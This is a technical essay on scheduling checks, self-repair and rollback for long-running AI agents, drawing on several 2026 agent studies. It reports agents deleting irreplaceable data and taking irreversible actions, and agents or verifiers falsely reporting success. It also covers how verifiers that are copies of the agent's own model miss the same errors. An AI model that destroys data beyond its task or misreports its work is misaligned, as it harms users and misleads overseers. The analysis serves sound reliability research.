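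A run can also succeed with the error still in place. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the build without repairing this mistake, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

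In early research on self-correction, models were asked to revise an answer without new information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that this does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison of three older models, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the most accurate model corrected 16.7%. Agents usually do get new information, since most actions return a result. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually got past explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse on necessary steps that no error message prompted.

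### After the first mistake

The most detailed record of what agents do after a mistake comes from Rahman and colleagues, who studied 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were tasks in a command-line terminal (which the researchers call computer use), 565 were attempts to fix reported problems in real software projects, and 102 were analyses of biological data. Most of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are well behind today's strongest.

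Annotators labelled a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step it was. The researchers then selected 1,423 runs for a public benchmark called TRAVERSE.

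| | Agent solved the task | Agent failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 | about 780 |
| Annotators found no single first mistake | about 810 | 588 |

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake, which Rahman and colleagues call recovery. This is a rough measure of self-repair because it includes successes with the error still in place and leaves out runs in which the agent corrected its first mistake but failed for another reason. The 588 failures without a first mistake, 43% of all failures, built up gradually from several weak decisions, so a model that treats work as either sound or wrong fits them poorly.

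In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged it. When agents did notice, it was usually because the environment had printed an error. When nothing had visibly failed, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These detection figures come from a language model that read the agents' reasoning, and Rahman and colleagues present their findings on recovery and detection as directional.

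The step labels also show that errors tend to follow errors. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these rates were about 14 and 11 times as high, at 40.4% and 58.1%. If each step depended only on the one before, 4.8% of all software steps and 11.2% of all computer-use steps would be wrong. The actual rates in the labelled data are 4.3% and 10.9%, so this simple description fits well.

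A correct step after a wrong one does not always repair the mistake, because a step can be a sensible response to files that are already wrong. In computer use, the step after a wrong one is correct 42% of the time, but agents solved only 19% of the runs that contained a mistake. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

Software agents solved the task 72% of the time after a mistake, far more often than computer-use agents, although they were worse at noticing the mistake. Their reasoning missed it in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each environment gives. A failing test exposes a software error that the agent's reasoning has missed, and a passing test confirms the fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but got no comparable help in fixing it. The overall figure of 30.5%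 mostly reflects computer use, which supplied 829 of the roughly 1,120 runs with a first mistake.

Within each domain, agents that noticed their mistake solved the task about as often as agents that did not, with a difference of at most two percentage points. One reason may be that noticing an error is easier than finding its source. The researchers asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in a finished run, and the best picked the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the labels did better than all six.

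The same pattern appeared under all four harnesses in the study, and the differences between harnesses followed the tasks agents had run on them. The comparison is observational because the researchers did not run every harness on the same tasks. Still, it suggests that a builder who wants more self-repair should first give the agent something like a test suite to run.

### Weaker and stronger models

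Li and Cai found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired few of its own errors. They ran it on two sets of tool-using tasks and had a stronger model mark every clear error. An error counted as corrected only if a later step tried to fix it and the record showed that the error or its effects were gone. The agent corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any. On customer-service tasks, where 28.7% of steps were wrong, the share of fully corrected runs was 3.4%. Training aimed at recovery raised the correction rate by only 2.5 percentage points over a standard training method.

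Agents repair many of their own errors, and stronger models repair a larger share. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of web, document and spreadsheet tasks. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers verified each one. Each error came with a description of what the record would have to show once the error was gone. Agents repaired 725 of the errors, or 52%. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was about as large on tasks where both models made errors, so easier tasks do not explain it. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent fixed the work without any sign that it had recognised a mistake.

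Repairing one error is often not enough to complete a task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired all their errors, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. The repair that matters for placing checks is therefore the one that removes the last remaining error.

*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in any of these studies. It gave six models 150 tasks each, modelled on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and identified the first error in 565 of the 900 runs. It counted a recovery if the agent finished the task or clearly resumed progress within its next ten decisions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered after 65.7% of its first errors and GPT-6.1 Sol after 49.3%, while the other four models recovered after between 21.6% and 25.6%. Driving off a road is easy to see and undo, but errors of perception, such as misreading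 the map, were harder to recover from, with a recovery rate of 19.6% across all models.

Chen and colleagues also report evidence that the harness may matter. All six models scored 0.9 to 10.0 points higher under a harness that kept a longer history and summarised it. The summaries helped agents avoid approaches that had already failed, but they could also preserve a mistake, as when Kimi-K3 replaced its correct objective with a different one after a summary. The two set-ups also presented the task instructions differently, so the history may not account for the whole gain.

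Agents have much more trouble with errors that have already ruined a run. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took failed runs of long desktop tasks and let the same agent resume 0 to 25 steps after the error, without any warning. GPT 5.5 completed at most 25.5% of these tasks in any of three attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 7.7%. From a clean start, the two models completed 85.0% and 68.9% of the shorter tasks used to build the long ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that no response in 95 failed runs removed the error. Both results underestimate self-repair, because a sample of failures leaves out every run that a repair saved.

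### A two-state chain

The simplest model with self-repair has two states, sound and wrong. At each step, sound work goes wrong with probability ε and wrong work becomes sound again with probability u. The probability that work is sound s steps after it passed a check is then

q(s) = u/(u + ε) + ε/(u + ε) × (1 − u − ε)^s

Without repair (u = 0), this probability is (1 − ε)^s, as in the factory model, and falls towards zero as the run gets longer. With repair, it levels off at u/(u + ε), where repairs and new errors balance.

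In the ten-step example, with an error rate of ε = 0.05 per step and a repair rate of u = 0.1 per step, an unchecked run ends with sound work 73.2% of the time, compared with 59.9% without repair. Repair also weakens the case for a check at step 5. The work is wrong at that point in 18.5% of runs, and the agent would repair 41% of these errors by step 10 (1 − 0.9^5). Some of the repaired runs would go wrong again, so 37% of the runs that were wrong at step 5 would end with sound work even without the rework that a rejection triggers.

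The recursion changes only in C(i, j), where the new q(s) replaces the product of step accuracies. Work that passes a perfect check is correct whether the agent made no mistakes or repaired them, so the harness can still start afresh from there.

The *GTAGym* results suggest realistic values for u. If GPT-6 Astra had a constant chance of recovering at each decision, its 65.7% recovery rate within ten decisions would correspond to a u of about 0.10. On the same assumption, u would be 0.066 for GPT-6.1 Sol and between 0.024 and 0.029 for the other four models. Whether agents repair office work or code at the same rates is unknown.

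| Repair probability per step | Sound result without checks | Cost with one check, after step 10 | Cost with checks after steps 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 20.0 | 18.1 |
| 0.025 | 63.9% | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.066 | 69.5% | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| 0.10 | 73.2% | 16.4 | 17.2 |

The check in the middle no longer lowers the expected cost when u rises above about 0.06. Repair also makes skipping all checks the better choice in more cases. At u = 0.1, checking lowers the expected cost only if a wrong result does at least about 24 in damage, compared with about 20 without repair.

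Self-repair is too rare to matter much for Qwen3-8B and the four weaker models in the video game, where the two-check plan stays best and its cost hardly changes. The two GPT models repair their mistakes often enough that the best plan drops the middle check. Still, ignoring self-repair adds little to the cost. Even at u = 0.1, the factory's two-check plan has a cost of 17.2 instead of 16.4, about 5% more.

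### More time to repair, more time to do damage

An early error gives the agent more steps in which to repair it, but it also affects more of the work before that happens. With u = 0.1 in the ten-step run, the two effects look like this:

| Error made at step | Chance that it lasts to step 10 | Average number of steps with the error present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 53% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 73% | 3.4 |
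| 10 | 100% | 1.0 |

Which errors matter most depends on what they cost. Suppose an unchecked run loses D if an error lasts to the end, and also loses h for every step with the error present. Moving an error one step earlier lowers the expected loss from D but adds to the expected loss from h. The earlier error does more harm overall if

h × (1 − u) > D × u

For u = 0.1, h must therefore be more than a ninth of D. If only the final result counts, as with a draft that nobody reads until it is finished, late errors are more dangerous and checks belong near the end. If the agent sends messages, places orders or changes a shared database along the way, h can be large and early checks are more useful.

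When a harness checks the final result anyway, a much smaller h is enough to make the middle check worthwhile again. Suppose the damage from failed attempts also counts, because restoring the files does not recall a message that was already sent. With u = 0.1, a single check at the end then costs 16.4 + 2.5h on average, while checks after steps 5 and 10 cost 17.2 + 1.5h. The two-check plan costs less once h exceeds about 0.8, which is slightly less than the cost of one step.

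Damage of this kind is common. Rahman and colleagues classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of failed runs as fresh errors and the rest as consequences of earlier ones. In the last third, 39% were fresh. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which has agents develop the same software through a series of stages, also found that inherited errors increasingly dominate the later stages. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, mostly overwritten files and deleted data, 75% were irreversible. More time doesn't help an agent repair irreversible damage, so a check has to come before the action.

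### Quick repairs and lasting errors

Oddly, with u constant at 0.1, the probability of sound work never falls below two thirds, however many steps the agent takes. For a run of 40 steps, the recursion therefore places only one check, at the end, for an expected cost of 63.0.

Real repairs are less evenly spread. Duan and colleagues found that half the repairs on desktop tasks came within two steps of the error, though the slowest took 78. Nearly half the errors on those tasks were still there when the recording ended. A better model therefore has two kinds of error, one that the agent soon repairs and another that remains until a check rejects the work.

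Suppose that 55% of errors are of the quick kind, with a 0.4 chance of repair at each step, and the other 45% last. For ten steps, this model gives almost the same answer as the constant rate, with 75.2% of unchecked runs ending in sound work and a single final check as the better of the two plans. For 40 steps, the answer is completely different:

| Checks in a 40-step run | Cost if u is always 0.1 | Cost with quick and lasting errors |
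|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 63.0 | 105.6 |
| Every 8 steps | 66.0 | 63.7 |
| Every 5 steps | 68.7 | 66.7 |

Under the factory model without repair, the best plan is to check every five steps, and the cost of doing so is within 10% of the lowest in both columns. Relying on steady self-repair that doesn't happen raises the cost by two thirds. A builder who doesn't know how an agent's repairs are distributed over time should therefore keep checking long runs, but somewhat less often than under the factory model.

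The age of an error also affects what the harness should do when it finds one. Suppose a check at step 5 rejects the work in the ten-step run with u = 0.1. The harness can start over, at an expected cost of 16.4, or let the agent continue without reporting the rejection and check again at step 10. Continuing costs 7 for the steps and the check, plus another 16.4 in the 63% of cases where the work is still wrong, for an expected total of 17.3. Continuing is better only if the work has more than a 43% chance of being sound by step 10. With quick and lasting errors, that chance is about a third, because most of the errors still present at step 5 are lasting ones.

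A harness could make this choice separately for each error if it could predict which ones the agent will repair. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that uses the task and up to five steps ending with the error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to repair, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test whether acting on the predictions improves results.

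### Telling self-repair from easy runs

A builder can't tell from final results alone how much an agent repairs its own mistakes. If an agent completes ten-step runs more often than its early errors would suggest, it may be repairing mistakes, or its errors may be concentrated in a few hard runs. Self-repair favours fewer checks, while hard runs favour more.

To find out whether the agent repairs its own errors, the builder can let it finish some runs without interruption, save the files and notes after every step, and run the verifier on the saved copies only afterward. A run that was wrong at step 5 and sound at step 10 contains a repair, which a mixture of easy and hard runs could not produce. The copies also show how old each error was when the agent repaired it, and therefore whether errors still present after a few steps are likely to last.

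## Errors that stay hidden until later steps

Factory models with imperfect inspection usually give each station a fixed miss rate, m, that doesn't depend on how long ago the defect was made. Chevalier and Wein's circuit-board model is a partial exception, because some of its defects only become detectable at a later test. Agents often make errors like these. For example, a file in the wrong format does no visible harm until another program tries to read it, so an earlier check may well pass it.

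A latent error is one that an immediate check would miss but a later check could find. Modeling such errors requires replacing the single miss rate m with d(g), the probability that a check finds an error g steps after the agent made it. The factory model is the special case where d(g) = 1 − m for every g. For a latent error, d(g) starts low and rises.

### A miss rate that depends on age

Suppose that errors in the ten-step run become visible three steps after the agent makes them, and that the check is otherwise perfect. By step 5, 22.6% of runs contain an error (1 − 0.95^5). A check at step 5 can find only errors from steps 1 and 2, which occur in 9.75% of runs. In another 12.9% of runs, the first error came at step 3, 4 or 5, and the check passes the work. The check therefore misses 57% of the runs that contain an error.

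The miss rate of this check depends on when it runs. It would miss every error after step 3 and 25% of the wrong runs after step 10. Because the errors are latent, repeating the check immediately finds nothing new, and the probability that passed work is sound stays at 86%. With a fixed miss rate of 57%, the second check would raise that probability to 91%. A check after step 8 finds every error from the first five steps.

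For a general d(g), the recursion must track a probability for each possible age of the error. Let w(s) be the probability that the first error came at step s. When a check at step j passes the work, Bayes' rule multiplies each w(s) by 1 − d(j − s), then rescales the results and the probability of no error so that they add up to 1. This generalizes the formula for x′ to errors of different ages.

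### Late evidence and unread evidence

A check can miss a fresh error for several reasons. Sometimes no evidence of the error exists yet. For example, if an agent designs a function that won't fit a component it hasn't written, there may be nothing to find until it writes the component. The harness can then only wait or have the agent do the later step sooner. In other cases the evidence is already in the record but nobody reads it, so a better verifier would help immediately and waiting would not. The correctness of some steps also depends on what the agent does next.

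*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* measured how often evidence of the error was available in 95 failed runs, mostly of multi-agent systems answering research questions. For each run, an annotator recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure, the step at which the failure surfaced, and any earlier observation that contradicted the mistaken belief. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the failure was 67% of the run.

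That second figure overstates how long the errors were undetectable. The study dates the failure to the step where the system issued its wrong answer or the run ended, so the 67% shows how long an error went uncorrected. The evidence in the record gives a better idea of when a check could have found it:

| Evidence against the error | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Already present when the error entered | 32 |
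| Appeared later, but before the failure surfaced | 36 |
| None before the failure surfaced | 27 |

Contradicting evidence was therefore present in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of these (88%), the agents could see the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

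Detection did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or a retry. No response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the mistake.

The study has serious limits. Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one, and the researchers report no agreement rate with human annotators on the same questions. They compared the starting points Claude marked with the decisive steps that people had marked in Who&When. The two were within one step in 59% of runs, and Claude's was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs, often because the plan already contained the mistake that a later step acted on. The two labels answer slightly different questions, so this is only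 a rough test.

The larger problem is that the sample includes only failed runs. As with self-repair, this leaves out runs that an agent rescued, so the 88% is probably too high for agents in general. The sample also doesn't show how often successful runs contain observations that seem to contradict sound work. If they often do, a verifier that reacts to every contradiction will raise many false alarms. The annotator judged that an independent verifier reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but nobody reran the agents with one in place.

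*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, including successful runs as well as the 1,184 that failed. The runs combined seven models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

Error messages and other signs of trouble were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. Part of this gap may exist because the errors in failed runs were harder to fix.

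For each failed run, the researchers marked three points. The decisive error, which determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. Lock-in, after which they saw no successful recovery, came around step 12, and the first visible sign of the error came around step 16. Half of the failed runs had 27 steps or fewer. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A harness with saved copies could still go back after lock-in, because lock-in describes only what the agent managed without help.

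In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to version control. A verifier that read only the record would have had little evidence of the error for most of that time, while one that checked the current directory would have found it at step 2. So d(g) depends on the verifier as well as on the error.

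The researchers showed this directly by having a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the first part of a run and predict whether the run had already passed lock-in. It caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the main requirements raised the rate from 3% to 22%. About 82% of the model's warnings were correct, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

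Waiting can also make an error harder to find, because later steps may hide its traces or overwrite the file that showed it. Agents sometimes fabricate a success as well. Zhao, Li and colleagues found this in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A late check that relies on the agent's own report may therefore do worse than an early one.

Errors can stay hidden much longer in a deployed system than in a benchmark. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one deployed system, found that failures lasted longest in parts that no test or person observed. People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, and finding a failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

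### Steps that only later work can judge

An annotator or verifier can judge a step by whether it met its local goal, such as a command doing what the agent intended, or by whether the task can still succeed afterwards. The two standards often disagree. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) describes a web agent that has to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment there. The task requires leaving, even though it looks like a step backwards. An agent that clicks the wrong button may be able to undo the mistake with the back button, so its chance of success barely changes.

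An agent can also carry out every step correctly while following a high-level strategy that cannot solve the task. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes into types, and this type was the most common. A verifier that compares each step with its local goal will pass all of these steps.

The alternative is to estimate Q, the probability that the agent will complete the task if it continues from the current state. One method restarts the agent from that state many times and labels the step good if any attempt succeeds. This is too generous, because with 16 attempts, a mistake that leaves a 10% chance of success is still labeled good 81% of the time. The share of attempts that succeed is more informative.

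Xi and colleagues trained a model to predict both Q and its change from one step to the next, and used it to choose among an agent's possible actions. With a small agent model and the widest search they tried, the agent scored 76.0 on a simulated shopping task, compared with 54.5 using a model trained on Q alone. The experiment did not use the predictions to trigger checks or rollbacks.

Q is in principle the better quantity for placing checks, because the choice between continuing and going back depends on the chance that continuing will work. In the ten-step run with self-repair, for example, continuing after a rejection was worthwhile only if the work had more than a 43% chance of being sound by the end. But Q depends on the agent, since a stronger one can succeed from a worse position, and estimating it takes many extra runs or a trained predictor. A local standard takes less work and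 gives an answer immediately. It is enough for steps with a clear test, such as code that must compile, but a harness that applies it to a plan or an exploratory step will reject useful detours and pass bad strategies.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) include a neutral label to avoid penalizing detours. Their annotators marked 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Neutral steps were the hardest for language models to judge, which the researchers attribute to a step's usefulness often becoming clear only later. They also label every step that depends on an error as harmful until the agent corrects the error. When they used step labels to help pick the best of eight runs, this rule raised the success rate from 50.9% to 64.2% with their best grader. With a weaker grader it lowered the rate from 52.8% to 49.1%, so the rule seems to help only when the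 grader can follow an error through later steps.

Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the first wrong step, because the correctness of later steps may become ambiguous. *AgentRx* (2026) marks the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. *CodeTracer* (2026) works backwards from a failing test to the earliest decision that caused it. Take a run where the agent makes an error at step 2, corrects it at step 4, makes an unrelated error at step 6, builds on it, and fails at step 10:

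| Labelling rule | Steps marked as wrong |
|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, first mistake | 2 |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | 2 |
| *AgentRx* | 6 |
| *CodeTracer* | 6 |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues, decisive error | 6 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2, 3 and 6 to 10 |

The error that caused the failure is four steps old at the end of the run, but under a rule that marks the first mistake, it would appear eight steps old. If a rule marks only unrepaired errors, the self-repair rate is zero by definition. A builder who takes the hazard from one dataset and the repair rate or d(g) from another may therefore count some errors twice and miss others.

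### Waiting and rework

In the ten-step run with a three-step delay, work that passes the check at step 5 can still contain errors from steps 3 to 5. The copy saved at step 5 contains at least one such error in 14.3% of runs (1 − 0.95^3). If the harness restores that copy whenever the final check rejects the work, every retry fails and the run never finishes unless the agent repairs the error itself.

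The remedy is to save a copy after every step and let a check certify older work. A check after step j shows that the copy from step j − 3 was sound, and the harness returns to that copy if a later check fails. Suppose that the final check can see every error, as when a finished program can at last run from start to finish. The run then has the following expected cost with one check in the middle:

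| Middle check after step | Share of wrong runs it passes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 20.8 |
| 5 | 57% | 19.8 |
| 6 | 46% | 19.2 |
| 7 | 39% | 18.9 |
| 8 | 33% | 19.0 |

The best place for the middle check moves from step 5 to step 7. A middle check after step 4 is worse than a single check at the end, which costs 20.0. Placing the middle check much later than step 7 doesn't help, because a rejection then discards most of the run. If the final check also missed errors from the last three steps, 14.3% of delivered results would be wrong however many checks came earlier.

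In a long run with rare errors, the delay changes the cost more than the spacing. Suppose the harness checks every k steps, each check costs v, and errors become visible after L steps. A rejection sends the agent back k + L steps, so the extra cost per step is about

v/k + ε × (k + L + v)

A delay of L steps before an error shows adds the same amount to the work lost per error, whatever the spacing k between checks. The best spacing is therefore still about √(v/ε), where v is the work of one check, in steps, and ε is the error rate per step. But with checks every five steps and v = 2, a delay of ten steps raises the work lost to each error from 7 steps to 17.

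The builder can also add a check that finds errors sooner, for instance by running a half-finished program on sample data. If errors were visible immediately, the ten-step run would cost 18.1 instead of 18.9. The more thorough check at step 5 would then be worth using at a cost of up to 2.65 instead of 2.

An action that cannot be undone can justify an earlier check. For example, an agent might send a message at step 6 that relies on everything in steps 1 to 5. If the middle check is at step 7, it comes after the message has gone out, and the first message sent is wrong in 22.6% of runs. Moving the check to step 5 lowers this to 14.3% and raises the cost of the run by 0.9. Counting the messages that retries send again, the earlier check prevents more damage than it adds in cost if each wrong message causes more than about 11 in damage, roughly the cost of the whole run without checks.

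If the task allows it, it is better for the agent to keep the message as a draft until a check after step 8, which can detect every error from the first five steps. The run's cost is then 19.0, almost the same as the lowest cost in the table, and no message relies on a mistake from those steps. Waiting until errors can be detected is dangerous when the agent can't postpone the irreversible action.

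### What a rollback can restore

All these calculations assume that restoring a saved copy removes the error. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the harness corrects only the context, files that the agent changed stay changed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that restoring the files can leave the agent's notes about them out of date. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the two together and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

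Keeping some memory matters because a restored agent may make the same mistake again. The annotator in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that returning the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had reached state that the agent shared with others. These are judgements about what would have happened, but they suggest that planning errors often recur on a retry.

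In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on desktop tasks that an agent had already failed. Within a few attempts, the agent solved more tasks when it resumed one step before the error than when it started over. Resuming from a random earlier step also worked better than starting over, though the advantage shrank with more attempts. This agrees with the factory model, where a shorter segment is more likely to succeed.

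The experiment relied on exact copies of earlier states, which a harness often can't get from a live website or someone else's server. Agents are poor at restoring such states themselves. The strongest open model that Bang and colleagues tested returned to an earlier state less than 1% of the time when it carried on working. Explicit instructions to return to a given state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the models. But in complete tasks, adding this kind of recovery changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate only from 70.3% to 71.8%, and the open model's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

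A bad restoration can itself be a latent error. The screen may look the same as before while a hidden settings file still contains the change. Bang and colleagues therefore compared the screen and also replayed the remaining actions of an earlier successful run from the restored state. They counted the restoration as good only if the task still succeeded.

Restoring a saved copy cannot undo every effect of an agent's actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not undo a disclosure, since whoever received the information still has it. A payment may be reversible only through a second transaction, and a restored agent that has forgotten the payment may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. When an error in an action that a restore cannot undo is discovered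 late, it requires compensation as well as rework, and even a check immediately before the action will miss an error that is still invisible at that point.

### The delay-time model

Operations research has a model of defects that take time to do harm, but it was developed for machine maintenance. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces it to papers by Christer (1982) and by Christer and Waller (1984). In this model, a machine runs normally until it develops a hidden defect that an inspector could notice. If nobody repairs the defect, the machine later fails, and the time between the defect's appearance and the failure is called the delay time, h. For example, a crack in a bearing is detectable for a while before the bearing breaks, and an inspection during that time can prevent the breakdown.

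Write F(x) for the probability that the delay time is at most x. With perfect inspections every T units of time, and defects equally likely to arise at any moment, the share of defects that cause a failure before the next inspection is

b(T) = (1/T) × ∫ F(x) dx, with x running from 0 to T

If defects arise at rate λ, an inspection costs v, a repair before failure costs r and a failure costs f, the cost per unit of time is

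( v + λT × [ (1 − b(T)) × r + b(T) × f ] ) / T

The planner chooses the T that makes this smallest. If delay times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five steps, checks every 2, 5 and 20 steps let 18%, 37% and 75% of defects turn into failures. In the delay-time model, a check must come before the defect causes a failure, whereas on the serial line it can come at any time after the defect.

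For agents, the window opens when a particular verifier could first detect the error. It closes when the agent delivers the result or takes an irreversible action that depends on the error. Before the window opens, the error exists but no check can detect it. In the example, this interval lasts three steps. The maintenance model doesn't need this interval because it measures time from when the defect becomes noticeable.

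Some of the model's assumptions would also have to change. The formula uses a fixed cost for an early repair, but an agent's rework grows with every step it has built on the error. The 2019 review reports that most delay-time analyses treat a machine as good as new after maintenance, but a restored copy with a latent error is not as good as new. The formula also assumes that defects arise at a steady rate and stay until someone repairs them, so correlated errors and self-repair would need their own terms. Because a run has a fixed end, the planner would include the window in the recursion instead of looking for one constant interval.

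The larger obstacle is data. *Semi-Markov and delay time models of maintenance* describes estimating the delay-time distribution as the bottleneck of the method, and gives a subjective and an objective way to estimate it. *Developing and testing the delay-time model* (1993) fitted an extended version to recorded data, letting a machine's age affect both the time until a defect becomes visible and the time from then to failure. An agent's position in its run might similarly affect both times.

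Existing agent studies don't give the distribution. Zhao, Li and colleagues recorded when a sign of the error first appeared in the run, which can be much later than when a suitable check could have found it. In the website example, it was 21 steps later. Runs on sandboxed benchmarks also provide little evidence about when the window closes. In 92 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, no action touched a shared or outside system.

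The saved copies that reveal self-repair could also supply the missing data, if the builder included successful runs and ran every candidate verifier on each copy. For each verifier, the window opens at the first copy it rejects, and the invisible interval is the time between the labelled error and that copy. The log of outside actions shows when the window closed. Errors that no verifier had found by the end of a run should stay in the data as intervals of unknown length, because leaving them out would make the delay look too short. Separate estimates for different types of error would help, since a wrong file path and a misunderstood requirement probably take very different amounts of time to become visible.

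## Verifiers built from the same model as the agent

The most convenient verifier for an agent's work is often a second copy of the model that did it. A copy can read plans and prose that no test program can judge, and the builder already has access to it. In the factory model, adding inspectors sharply reduces missed defects because their miss rates multiply. If one inspector passes 28% of defects, two pass 7.8% and three pass 2.2%.

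Multiplying the inspectors' miss rates works only if they miss defects for unrelated reasons. Copies of one model have the same weights and may read the same context as the agent, so an error that looked right to the agent can look right to every copy. Waiting can expose a latent error, but it may not help here because the verifier already has the evidence and misreads it.

### The common-cause formula

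Suppose that a share c of the agent's errors is invisible to every copy of the verifier, and that each copy misses any other error with probability β, independently of the other copies. An error then gets past m copies if it is invisible, or if it is visible and all m copies happen to miss it:

P(all m copies miss) = c + (1 − c) × β^m

An error that every copy overlooks for the same reason is a common-cause miss. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.2, one copy misses 28% of errors, but further copies help much less than the factory model predicts:

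| Copies | Errors that all copies miss | Prediction if misses were independent | Miss rate of the last copy on errors that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 49% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% | 79% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0.2% | 99% |

The last column shows what goes wrong with a constant miss rate m. The early copies catch most of the visible errors, so the errors that reach a later copy are mostly invisible. To repair the calculation for imperfect inspection, the harness can split wrong work into two states. After each pass, it multiplies the probability of a visible error by β, leaves the probability of an invisible error alone, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

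In the ten-step run, 40.1% of attempts end in wrong work. With a check at the end and rework after every rejection, 15.8% of delivered results are wrong with one copy of the verifier and 6.7% with three. Multiplying the three copies' miss rates, which assumes that they miss errors independently, would have predicted 1.4%.

These figures assume that the harness rejects the work if any copy objects. This rule also increases false alarms. If each copy rejects 5% of sound work for unrelated reasons, three copies reject 14.3% of it. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes the same problem in 1990s studies of human reviewers, where pooling independent readers could raise more false alarms. A majority vote among three copies would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss 19.4% of errors instead of 10.7%.

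A builder can estimate c and β by having three copies examine a set of known errors. If M1 is the share of errors missed by a given copy, M2 the share missed by both copies in a given pair, and M3 the share missed by all three, then β = (M2 − M3)/(M1 − M2) and c = (M1 − β)/(1 − β). The errors should be ones the agent made, since a verifier may spot planted errors or another model's mistakes and still miss the agent's own.

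### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a Pascal program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases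 and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

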